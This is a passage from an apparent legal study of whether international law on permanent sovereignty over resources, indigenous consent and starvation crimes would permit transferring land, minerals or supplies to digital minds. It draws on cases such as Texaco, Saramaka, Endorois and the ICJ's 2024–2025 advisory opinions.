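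In *Texaco v. Libya* (1977), the sole arbitrator, René-Jean Dupuy, had to choose between the 1962 and 1974 texts. Libya had nationalised the assets of two American oil companies, which brought a claim under their concession contracts. Dupuy treated Resolution 1803 as a statement of existing customary law because developing countries and major Western states had both voted for it. He did not accept the Charter's compensation rule as law because the main states whose companies invested abroad had rejected it. He also held that a state exercises its sovereignty when it signs a long-term contract and can therefore bind itself by one, and ordered Libya to perform the concessions. Libya had not taken part in the case but later settled by supplying the companies with oil. Arbitrators in two similar Libyan cases refused to order performance and left the companies to claim damages.

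The wider programme depended on rich countries that did not want it, and the General Assembly could not compel them. Its supporters also had conflicting interests, because high oil prices enriched some developing countries and impoverished others. During the debt crisis of the 1980s, many governments needed foreign loans and investment and signed investment treaties that promised foreign owners full compensation. Countries kept permanent sovereignty over their resources but did not obtain the redistribution of wealth that was meant to come with it.

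Advocates of digital minds might face a similar problem. If most states voted for a resolution giving digital minds a share of the world's minerals, but the states that hold those minerals voted against it, the resolution would be poor evidence of a new customary rule.

### What became customary law

The International Court of Justice accepted permanent sovereignty as customary law in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), which the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Uganda. Ugandan troops had occupied part of eastern Congo, and officers and soldiers had looted gold, diamonds and other resources.

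The Court nevertheless declined to apply permanent sovereignty to the looting, because it found no credible evidence that Uganda had a government policy of exploiting Congo's resources. It held Uganda responsible on other grounds, including the laws of war and an occupier's duty to prevent plunder, and in 2022 ordered it to pay $60 million for the damage to natural resources.

The judges explained the limits of that ruling in the International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences Arising from the Policies and Practices of Israel* (2024), an advisory opinion of 19 July 2024. If an occupying state pursues a policy of exploiting resources contrary to the law of occupation, the policy may violate permanent sovereignty as well. The Court found such a policy in the occupied Palestinian territory:

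- Israel gave settlements priority for water, while Palestinian communities suffered long and frequent cuts.
- Israeli-operated quarries received concessions in the part of the West Bank known as Area C and sent most of the material to Israel. Palestinian companies had reportedly received no quarrying permits there since 1994.
- Palestinian agricultural land shrank from about 2,400 square kilometres in 1980 to about 1,000 in 2010, which the UN bodies cited by the Court attributed to Israel's water and land policies.

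An occupier may administer natural resources and use their yield, but it must preserve their capital value and take no more than the occupation requires. The International Court of Justice found that Israel had broken this rule by diverting a large share of the resources to its own population. The settlers' needs could not justify the diversion, because transferring the settlers to the territory was itself unlawful. The Court also found that Israel had violated the Palestinian people's right to permanent sovereignty, and in paragraph 240 it described that right as an element of self-determination.

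### Whether the rule is peremptory

This description could greatly strengthen permanent sovereignty, because in the same opinion the Court called self-determination a peremptory norm "in cases of foreign occupation". If resource sovereignty is part of self-determination, an occupier arguably cannot avoid it by making a treaty with another state.

However, the Court did not call permanent sovereignty peremptory, and it would be difficult to give that status to the whole principle. States routinely limit their control of resources through mining contracts, investment treaties and agreements on shared rivers, and Resolution 1803 requires them to observe investment agreements. If no agreement could depart from any part of permanent sovereignty, many of these arrangements could be challenged. The peremptory part more plausibly covers a foreign power's seizure of resources from a people under occupation.

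Self-determination also creates duties owed to all states. Every state has a legal interest in protecting it, so a state could object to a violation even if it had lost nothing itself. The Court said that other states must not recognise the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence or help maintain it.

### Whether the state or its people owns the right

The Palestinian opinion concerned a people and a foreign state. Within an independent country, both the government and the population can claim permanent sovereignty, and the texts give each claim some support. Resolution 1803 refers to "peoples and nations". Article 21 of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights gives the right to peoples in one paragraph and to states in another.

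Schrijver treats states and peoples as joint holders of permanent sovereignty over natural resources. He argues that the principle began mainly as a set of rights and gradually acquired duties under the influence of self-determination and the right to development. Dam-de Jong similarly treats control of resources as an attribute of sovereignty for states and part of self-determination for peoples. In her view, the government exercises the right for both and must use it for national development and the people's well-being. She argues that the people must also be able to take part in the state's decisions.

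Wenar and Gilbert separate the two rights more sharply. In their account, a state holds its right against other states, and its citizens hold theirs against the state. They rely partly on the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which has said that the right to resources belongs to peoples and that states have only a delegated role. They also cite the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which in 2009 urged the Democratic Republic of the Congo to repeal mining contracts that were detrimental to "the Congolese people". No single community owned the minerals, so the Committee apparently meant the whole population.

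Wenar and Gilbert derive two limits on a government from the treaties. The "floor" requires it to use the benefits of natural resources first to secure its citizens' means of subsistence. The "wall" reserves all the benefits for public uses, even after everyone has enough to live on. A government that gave surplus oil revenue to digital minds could respect the floor but breach the wall, unless it could show that the gift was a public use.

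The Covenants support a guaranteed minimum for people's subsistence more firmly than a ban on transferring resources to digital minds. A government that leaves people hungry while it has oil money to spend probably violates their rights to food and subsistence, whatever it spends the money on. The African Charter's "exclusive interest" requirement gives a clear basis for a ban, but the Covenants' phrase "for their own ends" leaves room for gifts.

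Wenar and Gilbert also stress that the people's right is compatible with many economic systems. Mexico's constitution lets the nation transfer land to private owners, for example, while customary owners hold about 97% of the land in Papua New Guinea. Popular ownership requires that the people can hold the government to account for what it does with the resources, but it does not require a state mining company or a ban on exports.

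### Gümplová's reinterpretation

Many philosophers start with a moral principle and use it to judge existing rights to resources. Hillel Steiner, for instance, argues that every person is entitled to an equal share of the value of the world's natural resources, and proposes a 100% tax on their unimproved value to fund a global basic income. If digital minds counted as persons and multiplied into the trillions, almost all of that income would go to them.

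Gümplová starts instead from the existing law and asks what purposes justify it. One purpose was to correct the injustice of colonial powers taking resources. She also argues that a self-governing people needs control of its resources for two reasons. Mining, damming or clearing land changes the place where people live, so outsiders should not make these decisions for them. People also need the income and materials from those resources to meet basic needs and run their institutions.

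None of these reasons depends on a people being especially efficient at turning resources into well-being, so on Gümplová's account a super-beneficiary's greater gain would not be enough to displace a people's right. But she does not claim that the present system is the best possible, and someone who accepts Steiner's principle could agree with her about the law's purposes and still want to change the law.

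She also argues that, because the resources are meant to benefit the population, a government "abuses its power and acts unjustly" if it hands control to a foreign state or company without ensuring that its people benefit. She uses human rights to judge both how a government makes such decisions and how it shares the proceeds. This is a moral interpretation of the law, and no international court has adopted it as a general test for resource contracts.

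### The statist reply

On a statist view, the state holds the right and the people benefit through the state. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen wrote in 1950 that "peoples" in the UN Charter's clause on equal rights and self-determination probably meant states. Others accepted that peoples were distinct from states but doubted that peoples could hold or exercise rights independently. The drafting of the Covenants gives the statist view some support. Chile's proposal to give peoples permanent sovereignty failed partly because delegates thought peoples could not have sovereignty. Through the early 1970s, several General Assembly resolutions on permanent sovereignty referred only to states.

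There is also the practical argument that foreign buyers need to know who can sign a contract. If every sale required proof that the whole people had agreed to it and would benefit, buyers could never be sure they owned what they had paid for, and foreign governments would have an excuse to interfere.

Wenar and Gilbert reply that later law has settled the point. The Covenants give the right to "all peoples", and citizens can exercise it through elections and other political rights. When India tried to confine Article 1 to peoples under foreign domination, France, Germany and Pakistan objected. The 2024 advisory opinion also supports their view, because the Court named the Palestinian people, not a state, as the holder of permanent sovereignty. But that dispute was about occupation, and the people's claim was against a foreign power.

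Wenar and Gilbert's argument is weakest on state practice. They say that every state by default lets its companies buy resources from governments that are wholly unaccountable to their citizens, and they estimate that more than half of internationally traded oil should count as stolen goods. They regard these purchases as violations of existing law, but customary law depends on what states do and accept as lawful. If almost every state permits the purchases, it is hard to argue that custom makes popular consent a condition of a valid sale.

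A people's claim to its natural resources is stronger under the Covenants than under customary law. A treaty body can find that a government has failed its people, but a foreign buyer can usually still rely on that government's signature to buy the resources.

### Consent and benefit in Western Sahara

The Court of Justice of the European Union has examined what a people must receive when others trade in its resources. Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, which the United Nations lists as a non-self-governing territory. The Polisario Front, a movement seeking independence, has challenged several agreements between the EU and Morocco that covered the territory's products or fishing waters.

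On 4 October 2024, the Court upheld the annulment of EU decisions approving two such agreements, one on tariffs and one on fishing. EU institutions had consulted people and organisations in the territory, but the Court held that this consultation did not amount to the consent of the people of Western Sahara, most of whom live outside the territory, many in refugee camps in Algeria.

The Court accepted presumed consent in place of explicit consent if an agreement imposed no obligations on the people and gave them a specific, tangible, substantial and verifiable benefit from the use of their resources. The benefit had to be proportionate to the extent of the exploitation, and there had to be a regular way to check that the people received it. The two agreements did not meet these conditions. In a separate judgment on the same day, the Court ruled that labels on melons and tomatoes from the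 territory must give Western Sahara, not Morocco, as their origin.

The Court let the tariff arrangements continue for a year. In October 2025, shortly before that period ended, the EU and Morocco signed a new agreement that again gave goods from Western Sahara preferential tariffs. The EU presented funding for projects in the territory and aid for the refugees as benefits to the people. The Polisario Front rejected the agreement and said the people had not consented. Later that month, the UN Security Council backed Morocco's plan for autonomy under its sovereignty as a basis for negotiations, while calling for a solution that provided for self-determination.

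The judgments bind EU institutions, not the rest of the world, and presumed consent is a weaker safeguard than a vote. A court using the same test might accept a deal that supplied minerals to digital minds, but only if the people received a return that matched the scale of the extraction. Benefits to the minds would not count towards that return.

### A foreign power takes the resources

Suppose a foreign state occupies a region rich in copper and lithium, mines both, and sends the metal home to build computers for digital minds. An occupier may use resources only as far as the occupation requires, and the occupation does not require improving the lives of digital minds. The exception for looting soldiers in the Congo case would not apply, because the mining is deliberate state policy. The mining would therefore violate both the law of occupation and permanent sovereignty.

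If the occupier built the data centres inside the occupied region, it might argue that the digital minds were now part of the local population. The Court's ruling on settlers does not fit this case exactly, because it relied on a ban on transferring the occupier's own civilian population, and digital minds may not be civilians. But an occupier must administer the territory for the benefit of the people already there, and it could hardly satisfy this duty by creating new beneficiaries of its own choosing.

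The rules contain no exception for an occupier that can make better use of the resources, however large the benefit. Israel's obligations included returning land and other property it had taken, and an occupier acting for digital minds could face similar demands. Other states should not help the occupier keep the proceeds.

The law is less clear if a foreign company or armed group seizes the mine without acting under a state policy. After *Armed Activities*, permanent sovereignty may not apply directly, and the victims would then have to rely on other rules, such as the laws of war.

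### A government gives its own resources away

Now suppose that no foreign power is involved. A government gives a company a 50-year concession over the country's lithium, free of charge, and the company uses all of it for digital minds. Residents have enough to live on, so the subsistence clause does not apply. Whether the deal violates permanent sovereignty depends on who owns the right and on what the people receive:

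| The deal | If the state owns the right | If the people own it and must benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The government sells at a fair price and spends the money on residents | Lawful | Lawful if the public can hold the government to account |
| The government sells at a fair price and its leaders keep the money | Probably no violation of this rule | Violation |
| The government gives the lithium away | Probably no violation of this rule | Violation |
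| The people approve the gift in a free and informed vote | Lawful | Unsettled |

Permanent sovereignty does not prevent digital minds from acquiring a country's minerals. If digital minds, or the companies that run them, became rich enough, they could buy most of the world's supply and comply with the rule every time, because the people would benefit from each sale by receiving the price.

The last row is unsettled because Wenar and Gilbert's account can be read two ways. They describe the people's right as discretionary, which suggests that voters may give resources away. But their "wall" reserves the benefits of resources for public uses, and a gift to digital minds may not be one. A vote would at least answer the objection that the government had given away something that belonged to the people.

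The outcome in the second and third rows depends on whether the well-being clause binds the government. A state party to the African Charter has accepted the strict wording of Article 21. Elsewhere, lawyers would have to show that the clause in Resolution 1803 has itself become customary law. The International Court of Justice accepted the principle of permanent sovereignty as custom without ruling on that clause. The *Texaco* award treated the resolution as customary law, but the dispute concerned contracts and nationalisation, not a government's duties to its own people.

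On the statist reading, the law could even help the company keep the lithium. A later government might want to cancel the concession and use the revenue for its citizens. It could nationalise the mine, but it would owe "appropriate" compensation, and the company would argue that the state had to observe the agreement in good faith. An arbitrator who followed *Texaco* might order the new government to keep supplying the digital minds for the rest of the 50 years.

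## Indigenous land, consent and the argument from more productive use

European lawyers once defended taking indigenous peoples' land by arguing that Europeans would make better use of it. The argument that resources should go to super-beneficiaries, digital minds that would benefit more from them, has the same form. Courts have since rejected the colonial argument, and the law now requires a people's free, prior and informed consent, at least when a project could deprive them of their land. This requirement is one of the most important rules for any transfer of indigenous land to digital minds.

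### The argument from cultivation

In 1689, the English philosopher John Locke estimated that an acre of English wheat land gave mankind a benefit worth five pounds a year, and that an equally fertile acre in America gave less than a thousandth of that. He argued that enclosing and farming land took nothing from others, because farming increased the total stock of goods.

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel turned a similar idea into a rule for nations in *The Law of Nations* (1758). He argued that every nation has a natural duty to cultivate its land. In his view, peoples who lived by hunting or herding used more land than they would need for farming, so they could not complain if more crowded and industrious nations settled part of it. But he condemned Spain's conquest of Mexico and Peru, and praised colonists in North America who had bought their land from its inhabitants.

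The United States Supreme Court avoided relying on this argument in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823). One side claimed land in Illinois through a purchase from Native American tribes, and the other had bought it from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall declined to decide whether abstract principle allows farmers and merchants to expel hunters. He ruled for the government's buyer because only the European power that discovered a territory, and later the United States, could acquire it from the tribes. The tribes kept just a right to occupy it. But he also wrote that leaving them in possession would have left the country a wilderness, so productive use still helped to excuse the result. In *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that Congress could take land held under this right of occupancy without paying for it, unless it had already recognised the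 tribe's ownership.

### The end of empty land

Under the doctrine of terra nullius, a state could acquire territory that belonged to no one by occupying it. European powers stretched the doctrine to cover inhabited land, partly by using Vattel's argument.

The International Court of Justice rejected this extension in its 1975 advisory opinion on Western Sahara. It held unanimously that the territory was not terra nullius when Spain colonised it in 1884. States at the time generally acquired land from socially and politically organised peoples by making agreements with local rulers, which would have been unnecessary if the land had belonged to no one.

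Australia's highest court applied the same reasoning to land ownership in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). Eddie Mabo and other Meriam people claimed land on the Murray Islands in the Torres Strait. Queensland argued that the British Crown had become the owner of all the land when it annexed the islands in 1879.

The Meriam were devoted gardeners, so Justice Brennan doubted that Vattel's argument would have justified taking their islands even on its own terms. The judges could have ruled narrowly for them by placing them higher "in the scale of social organization" than peoples whose claims earlier courts had ignored. Brennan refused to rank peoples in this way. He concluded that the old theory was factually false and depended on racial discrimination, and the Court held by six to one that the Meriam's title had survived annexation. But the Court did not question British sovereignty, and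 governments could still extinguish native title, for example by granting the land to someone else.

### How far the rejection covers digital minds

The colonial argument and the argument for super-beneficiaries both assume that a resource should go to whoever gains most from it. Both add that a newcomer would gain more than the people already there, and conclude that the newcomer's claim must override theirs.

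The two arguments measure the gain differently. Colonists judged their own claims to the land. Locke valued an acre in America by what its produce would sell for in England, which left out much of what the land meant to the people living on it, and colonial governments rarely weighed those people's losses impartially against the settlers' gains. The argument for super-beneficiaries depends on an impartial comparison in which each being's well-being counts equally. In practice, though, the company that wanted the land might also be the one reporting its digital minds' well-being.

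Brennan's criticism of the colonial theory would not defeat an accurate and impartial comparison. The *Western Sahara* opinion is more useful because the Court made a territory's status depend on whether an organised people lived there, not on how much they produced. Inhabited land would therefore not count as empty just because a digital mind would gain more from it. But neither decision prevents a state that already governs a territory from taking land there under its own laws. The rules on consultation and consent cover such takings.

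### When a state must consult and when it needs consent

An Indigenous people's consent is free if nobody has pressured them, prior if they give it before the project begins, and informed if they have full information about the project's likely effects. They decide through their own institutions and customs.

An earlier treaty, the International Labour Organization's Convention 107 of 1957, let states remove indigenous populations without their consent "in the interest of national economic development". A government could have used that exception to make an argument much like Vattel's. The organisation replaced it in 1989 with Convention 169, which has no such exception:

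- Article 14 recognises indigenous and tribal peoples' ownership of the land they traditionally occupy.
- Under Article 15, a state that owns the minerals must consult these peoples before it permits exploration or mining. They must share in the benefits wherever possible and receive fair compensation for damage.
- Under Article 16, a state may relocate them only as an exceptional measure and with their free and informed consent. If it cannot obtain consent, it may still relocate them after a legal procedure in which they can be effectively represented.

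Only 24 states have ratified Convention 169, and they do not include the United States, China, Canada or Australia. The Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the United Nations (2007) adopted by 143 votes to four with 11 abstentions, has much wider support but is not a treaty. Article 26 gives indigenous peoples the right to own, use, develop and control their traditional lands. What a state must do before it interferes depends on what it plans:

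| Plan | Requirement in the Declaration |
|---|---|
| Relocate a people (Article 10) | Free, prior and informed consent, and agreement on fair compensation |
| Store hazardous materials on its land (Article 29) | Free, prior and informed consent |
| Approve a project affecting its land or resources (Article 32) | Consultation in good faith "in order to obtain" consent |
| Use its land for military activities (Article 30) | A relevant public interest, or the people's agreement or request |

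The drafters wrote a public-interest exception into Article 30 but not into Article 10, which suggests that they did not want states to relocate a people merely because others would benefit. Article 46 allows limits on all the rights in the Declaration, but only where they are strictly necessary to respect the rights of others and to meet the "most compelling requirements of a democratic society". If a country gave digital minds legal rights, its government could try to rely on this clause, but it would have to show that it could not use other land instead.

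The Declaration's legal weight is disputed. Bankes, in *International Human Rights Law and Natural Resources Projects Within the Traditional Territories*, reports that Canada argued in a 2009 arbitration that neither Convention 169 nor the Declaration reflected customary law. But in 2007 Belize's Supreme Court had held that Article 26 of the Declaration reflected a growing consensus and general principles of international law on indigenous land.

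The ICCPR also supports a consent requirement, independently of either text. In *Poma Poma v. Peru*, the Human Rights Committee held that a state needs the free, prior and informed consent of a minority's members, not just consultation, for a measure that substantially compromises the minority's culturally significant economic activities. The ICCPR binds both Canada and the United States, though the Committee's views do not.

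### *Saramaka v. Suriname*

The most detailed test comes from a case about logging and mining on the land of the Saramaka, descendants of Africans who escaped slavery in the seventeenth century and settled in the forests of Suriname. They numbered between 25,000 and 34,000 at the time of the case. A dam built in the 1960s had already flooded half their territory, according to Both ENDS's *Ten years after ground-breaking ruling the Saramaka are still fighting*. Between 1997 and 2004, the government granted at least four logging concessions and several mining concessions on what remained.

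Under Surinamese law, the state owned the land and all its natural resources. A 1982 decree required officials to respect the Saramaka's villages and farms unless this was "contrary to the general interest", which included any project in an approved development plan. In 2007, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that such laws gave the Saramaka only a privilege that the state could withdraw, whereas the American Convention on Human Rights gave them a right to collective title. The Saramaka were not indigenous to the region, but the Court gave them the same protection as indigenous peoples because they had a similar relationship with their land.

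Their property right was not absolute. A state may restrict it under a law that already exists, if the restriction is necessary, proportionate and aimed at a legitimate objective in a democratic society. The Court added a further condition for indigenous and tribal peoples, which is that the restriction must not deny their survival as a people. To make sure of this, a state must follow three safeguards before it grants a concession:

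1. The people must participate effectively in the decision, through its own customs and from an early stage.
2. It must receive a reasonable share of the benefits.
3. Independent experts must assess the environmental and social impact.

Suriname had followed none of them. One of its officials testified that he consulted the Saramaka only if an area contained sacred sites, cemeteries or farm plots. The Saramaka received nothing for the timber, and the logging companies built poor bridges that blocked creeks, which flooded the forest and cut off water for drinking, fishing and irrigation.

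Gold was a harder case because the Saramaka had not traditionally used it. The Court still applied the safeguards to gold mining because the mining would affect water the Saramaka depended on. The same reasoning would cover lithium or copper that a people had never mined, if extracting it damaged their rivers or pasture. The safeguards would also cover data centres, because the Court defined a "development or investment plan" as any proposed activity that might affect the integrity of the land and its resources.

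The Inter-American Court required free, prior and informed consent, as well as consultation, for large projects with a major impact on the territory. This is the best-known part of the judgment, but it did not decide the case, because no large-scale mining had yet taken place. Suriname lost because it had ignored the ordinary safeguards. The Court also overstated the support for its consent requirement. It said that other international bodies had required states to obtain consent, but the UN anti-discrimination committee it cited had recommended only that consent "be sought". Both ENDS therefore goes too far when it describes the ruling as a ban on any concession without the inhabitants' permission.

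### Later cases in Africa and the Americas

In the *Endorois* case, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights extended the consent rule to Africa. In the 1970s, Kenya had removed the Endorois, a herding people of about 60,000, from land around Lake Bogoria to create a game reserve of roughly 107 square kilometres. The Commission decided in 2009 that Kenya had violated their rights to property, religion, culture, natural resources and development. It considered the displacement disproportionate to any public need the reserve served. Some families had received about 3,150 Kenyan shillings each, then worth around £30, which the Commission did not accept as adequate compensation. It recommended that Kenya return the land, compensate the Endorois for their losses and pay them royalties from economic activities there.

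The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ruled on a similar dispute in 2017. Kenya had ordered the Ogiek, a people of about 20,000 who traditionally live by hunting and gathering, to leave the Mau Forest, which covers some 400,000 hectares. The government said it was protecting the forest and its water supply. The Court accepted that conservation could justify restricting property rights, but found that logging and settlement by other people had done most of the damage, so evicting the Ogiek was neither necessary nor proportionate. It found that Kenya had violated their rights to property, culture and natural resources, among others, but not their right to life, which it interpreted as protecting physical existence rather than a way of life. In 2022 it ordered Kenya to give the Ogiek collective title to their ancestral land and pay them 157.85 million shillings, about $1.3 million.

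These two cases are especially relevant to digital minds because Kenya's stated purposes included protecting wildlife and forests. Neither body treated that aim as illegitimate. A government that took land for digital minds might therefore persuade a court that its purpose was legitimate, but it would still have to prove that it needed this particular land and that the harm to the people was proportionate.

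*Lhaka Honhat v. Argentina* (2020) comes closer to the old dispute over cultivation. The case concerned 132 indigenous communities in the province of Salta, many of whose members lived by hunting, gathering and fishing. Settlers had brought in cattle, put up fences and cut timber. The Inter-American Court found that Argentina had violated the communities' right to property. It also found violations of their rights to food, water, a healthy environment and cultural identity, but the judges split three to three on these and the president cast the deciding vote. The Court ordered Argentina to grant a single collective title to 400,000 hectares, move the settlers and their cattle off that land, and set up a $2 million development fund. Private settlers had done most of the harm, so the ruling would help a people whose land a company had occupied without a licence.

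In March 2025 the Inter-American Court published two further judgments on land that states wanted for other uses. In the 1980s, Brazil had moved about 300 Quilombola families, descendants of enslaved Africans, to make room for a rocket launch centre at Alcântara. The Court ordered Brazil to give the communities collective title to about 78,000 hectares. The other case concerned the Tagaeri and Taromenane, who live without outside contact in an oil-producing part of the Ecuadorian Amazon. The Court held that Ecuador must take precautions against serious or irreversible harm to them even when the effects of an oil project are scientifically uncertain. A people that refuses all contact cannot be consulted, so a state can hardly claim that they have consented to a project on their land.

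### Whether consent is a veto

Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States cast the only votes against the UN Declaration in 2007. They objected, among other things, that a consent requirement could let one part of the population veto the decisions of an elected government. All four later endorsed the Declaration, but the United States said in 2010 that it understood the text to require meaningful consultation, not necessarily agreement. Suriname voted in favour but said that the level of consultation depended on the circumstances.

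The objection is reasonable for projects that many other people need. An ordinary landowner cannot stop a railway if the state expropriates the land lawfully and pays for it, so a binding refusal would give indigenous peoples more power than other owners have. The usual reply is that most owners can buy somewhere else to live, while a people that loses its territory may cease to exist as a people. Indigenous peoples are also often small minorities, so a majority that wants their land can easily outvote them.

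In 2009 James Anaya, then the UN's expert on indigenous peoples' rights, proposed an intermediate position. He thought the need for consent grows with a project's impact, but he did not think the Declaration gave indigenous peoples a general veto. On this view, a significant, direct impact creates a strong presumption that the project should not go ahead without consent, and in some cases the presumption becomes a prohibition.

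This fits the texts better than either extreme. "In order to obtain" consent describes the aim of a consultation, and the drafters could have used the stricter wording of Article 10 if they had wanted every project to require agreement. But a state that has already decided to approve a mine is not consulting in good faith. A UN Human Rights Council document also extends the consent standard beyond resource projects to legislation and to other state and industry activities that affect indigenous land and culture.

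The next disagreement is over what counts as a large impact, which can depend heavily on what the affected area is compared with. Three Sámi sisters complained to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child about an exploration permit covering 390 hectares. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court considered this relatively small, but according to the complaint, it had compared the area with the land of three herding communities when only one was directly affected. The sisters also argued that a new project must be assessed together with earlier ones and with climate change. Without such a rule, a government could take a territory in pieces, each too small to require consent.

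### The land transfer without the people's consent

In the land transfer, the company clears all the land the people lives from. If the people is indigenous or tribal, the project would almost certainly require its consent under *Saramaka* and *Endorois*, and under Article 10 of the Declaration if anyone had to move. Convention 169 is less strict, since it permits relocation without consent in exceptional cases. But the relocation must be necessary, and using this land is not necessary just because digital minds would gain more from it. The state would have to explain why the company could not mine or build elsewhere.

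A court could consider the size of the benefit when deciding whether a restriction is proportionate. But the benefit could not justify this transfer under *Saramaka*, because a restriction that denies a people's survival is unlawful even if it meets the other conditions. The Inter-American Court did not provide for weighing that survival against the gains of others.

A smaller project would be much easier to justify. Suppose the company wanted 50 hectares of a large forest territory for a data centre, and independent experts found that it would not seriously affect water, hunting or farms. The state would have to consult the people and ensure that they received a reasonable share of the benefits, but their refusal would probably not be decisive. Sharing the benefits could still be difficult, because a data centre that existed only to make its digital minds happy might earn no money, and the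 people could not share in the minds' happiness. The company would have to offer something else, such as rent, electricity or jobs.

A state could not carry out the full transfer by paying compensation alone, because Article 10 also requires the people's consent. After an unlawful taking, Article 28 provides for restitution, or for fair compensation if restitution is impossible. Unless the people freely agrees otherwise, compensation means land of equal quality, size and legal status, or money or other appropriate redress.

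In both cases described above, the court ordered money in addition to collective title to the land. The Ogiek's compensation comes to about $67 per person, and the fund in *Lhaka Honhat* to $5 per hectare of the land concerned. A company building data centres could easily afford many times these amounts, so a rule that required only payment would hardly constrain it.

Smallholders who are neither indigenous nor tribal generally have no right under these instruments to refuse a project, even if they would lose their entire means of subsistence. They would have to rely on ordinary property law, the rules against forced eviction, and the argument that they are a people, or part of one, under common Article 1.

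## Starvation and deprivation as international crimes

A state that breaches a human rights treaty or unlawfully takes a people's resources is itself responsible and may have to return land or pay compensation. International criminal law instead punishes individuals, such as the minister who ordered the policy. Its main text is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Under the Statute, depriving people of food, water or medicine can amount to the war crime of starvation, the crime against humanity of extermination, or genocide.

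Officials who moved these things to digital minds would intend to benefit the minds, and would foresee human deaths without wanting them. Whether they had committed a crime would depend largely on the state of mind each offence requires.

### Starvation as a method of warfare

For most of history, the laws of war let armies starve civilians. *Famine Crimes in International Law* (Marcus, 2003) cites the Lieber Code of 1863, which allowed the Union army to starve an enemy, "armed or unarmed", to hasten surrender. After the Second World War, a tribunal at Nuremberg considered the siege of Leningrad, in which more than a million people died. It ruled that a commander could lawfully starve a besieged place into surrender, though the judges said they might wish the law were different.

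States changed the rule in 1977, when they adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the main treaties protecting people in war. Article 54 prohibits starving civilians as a method of warfare. It also forbids armies from destroying or removing food, crops or water supplies for the specific purpose of denying them to civilians as sustenance, "whatever the motive".

The Rome Statute made starvation a crime in Article 8(2)(b)(xxv), but only in wars between states. In 2019 the ICC Assembly of States Parties added the same crime for civil wars, with four elements:

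1. The accused took away, or withheld, things that civilians needed to stay alive.
2. The accused meant to starve them as a method of warfare.
3. This happened during a civil war and was connected with it.
4. The accused knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict.

The crime does not require a death. The amendment binds only states that accept it, and lagen.nu's *Amendment to article 8 of the Rome Statute* (2019) lists 25 such states.

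The Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes, lists cuts to electricity, water and fuel as examples of deprivation. Ordering utilities to supply data centres before households could therefore count as deprivation. But a government can commit the war crime of starvation only during an armed conflict, whatever its intent.

### The warrants of November 2024

On 21 November 2024, ICC judges issued arrest warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, and Yoav Gallant, its former defence minister, over the war in Gaza. Lawyers widely regard these as the first international warrants for the war crime of starvation. ABILA's *Starvation as a Crime Against Humanity* (2025), a proposal from a study group of American international lawyers, cites them as authority for the view that starvation can amount to murder or persecution as a crime against humanity.

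To issue a warrant, judges need only reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime. They found such grounds for murder, based on deaths from malnutrition and dehydration, but could not conclude from the prosecutor's material that every element of extermination was present. Israel rejects the accusations and disputes the Court's jurisdiction. In July 2025 the judges refused to withdraw the warrants while they reconsidered jurisdiction, and at the end of the year neither man was in custody.

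### What an occupying state must supply

The International Court of Justice does not try individuals, but it has advised on what an occupying state must supply. The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of Israel in relation to the Presence and Activities* (2025) gives the votes on its advisory opinion of 22 October 2025:

| Israel's obligation in the occupied Palestinian territory | Vote |
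|---|---|
| Ensure that people have essential supplies, including food, water, shelter, fuel and medical care | Unanimous |
| Not use starvation of civilians as a method of warfare | Unanimous |
| Agree to and facilitate relief, including from the UN, while people lack adequate supplies | 10 to 1 |
| Respect, protect and fulfil the population's human rights | 10 to 1 |

Vice-President Sebutinde cast both dissenting votes.

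*Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025) states that an occupier must provide essential supplies to the fullest extent of its means and must not impede others from providing them. Israel blocked all aid to Gaza from 2 March to 18 May 2025, and the Court found that the population was inadequately supplied. It did not rule on whether Israel had broken the law, because the General Assembly had not asked, but it said that Israel's conduct raised "serious concerns". The Court also wrote that the duty to protect life "requires" states to address widespread hunger, whereas the Human Rights Committee had said only that they "should".

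These duties would restrict an occupier that wanted food, fuel or medical supplies for digital minds. The Fourth Geneva Convention lets an occupier requisition food and medical supplies only for its forces and administrators, and only after taking civilians' needs into account. An occupier might claim that digital minds running the administration counted as administrators, but it would still have to consider civilians' needs.

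The Court held that an occupier's security interests are not a free-standing exception to these duties, and that any limit must rest on a specific rule. The well-being of digital minds would not be a free-standing exception either. The state could breach these duties without wanting anyone to starve, although proving that its officials had committed a crime would require more than proving the breach.

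### Extermination

Extermination can happen in peacetime. The Rome Statute defines it as including the intentional infliction of conditions of life "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", and it gives depriving people of food and medicine as an example. A prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused killed at least one person, which can include killing by inflicting such conditions;
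- the killing was part of a mass killing of civilians;
- it was also part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against a civilian population, and the accused knew of the attack.

An "attack" need not involve weapons, but under the Rome Statute it must follow from a policy of a state or organisation.

ABILA cites a 2022 judgment of the Khmer Rouge tribunal in Cambodia as authority that starvation can amount to extermination. But in 2016 the tribunal's appeal judges overturned a finding of extermination over the forced evacuation of Phnom Penh, in which many people died of hunger, exhaustion and illness. They held that the evidence did not show an intent to kill on a massive scale.

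### Genocide by conditions of life

Genocide does not require a war either. Article 6(c) of the Rome Statute (reproduced in Global Health Rights' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, 1998) covers deliberately inflicting on a group conditions of life calculated to destroy it physically, in whole or in part. The ICC's list of elements, in vLex's *Article 6 Genocide*, gives examples such as withholding food or medical services and systematically expelling people from their homes. The conditions do not have to destroy the group.

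Genocide must target a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so a government that starves people because they are poor does not commit it. The perpetrator must also intend to destroy the group "as such", and Marcus explains that knowing a policy will destroy the group is not enough. In 2001 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia considered whether foreseeable destruction should suffice, but it was not sure that this was customary law and applied the stricter test.

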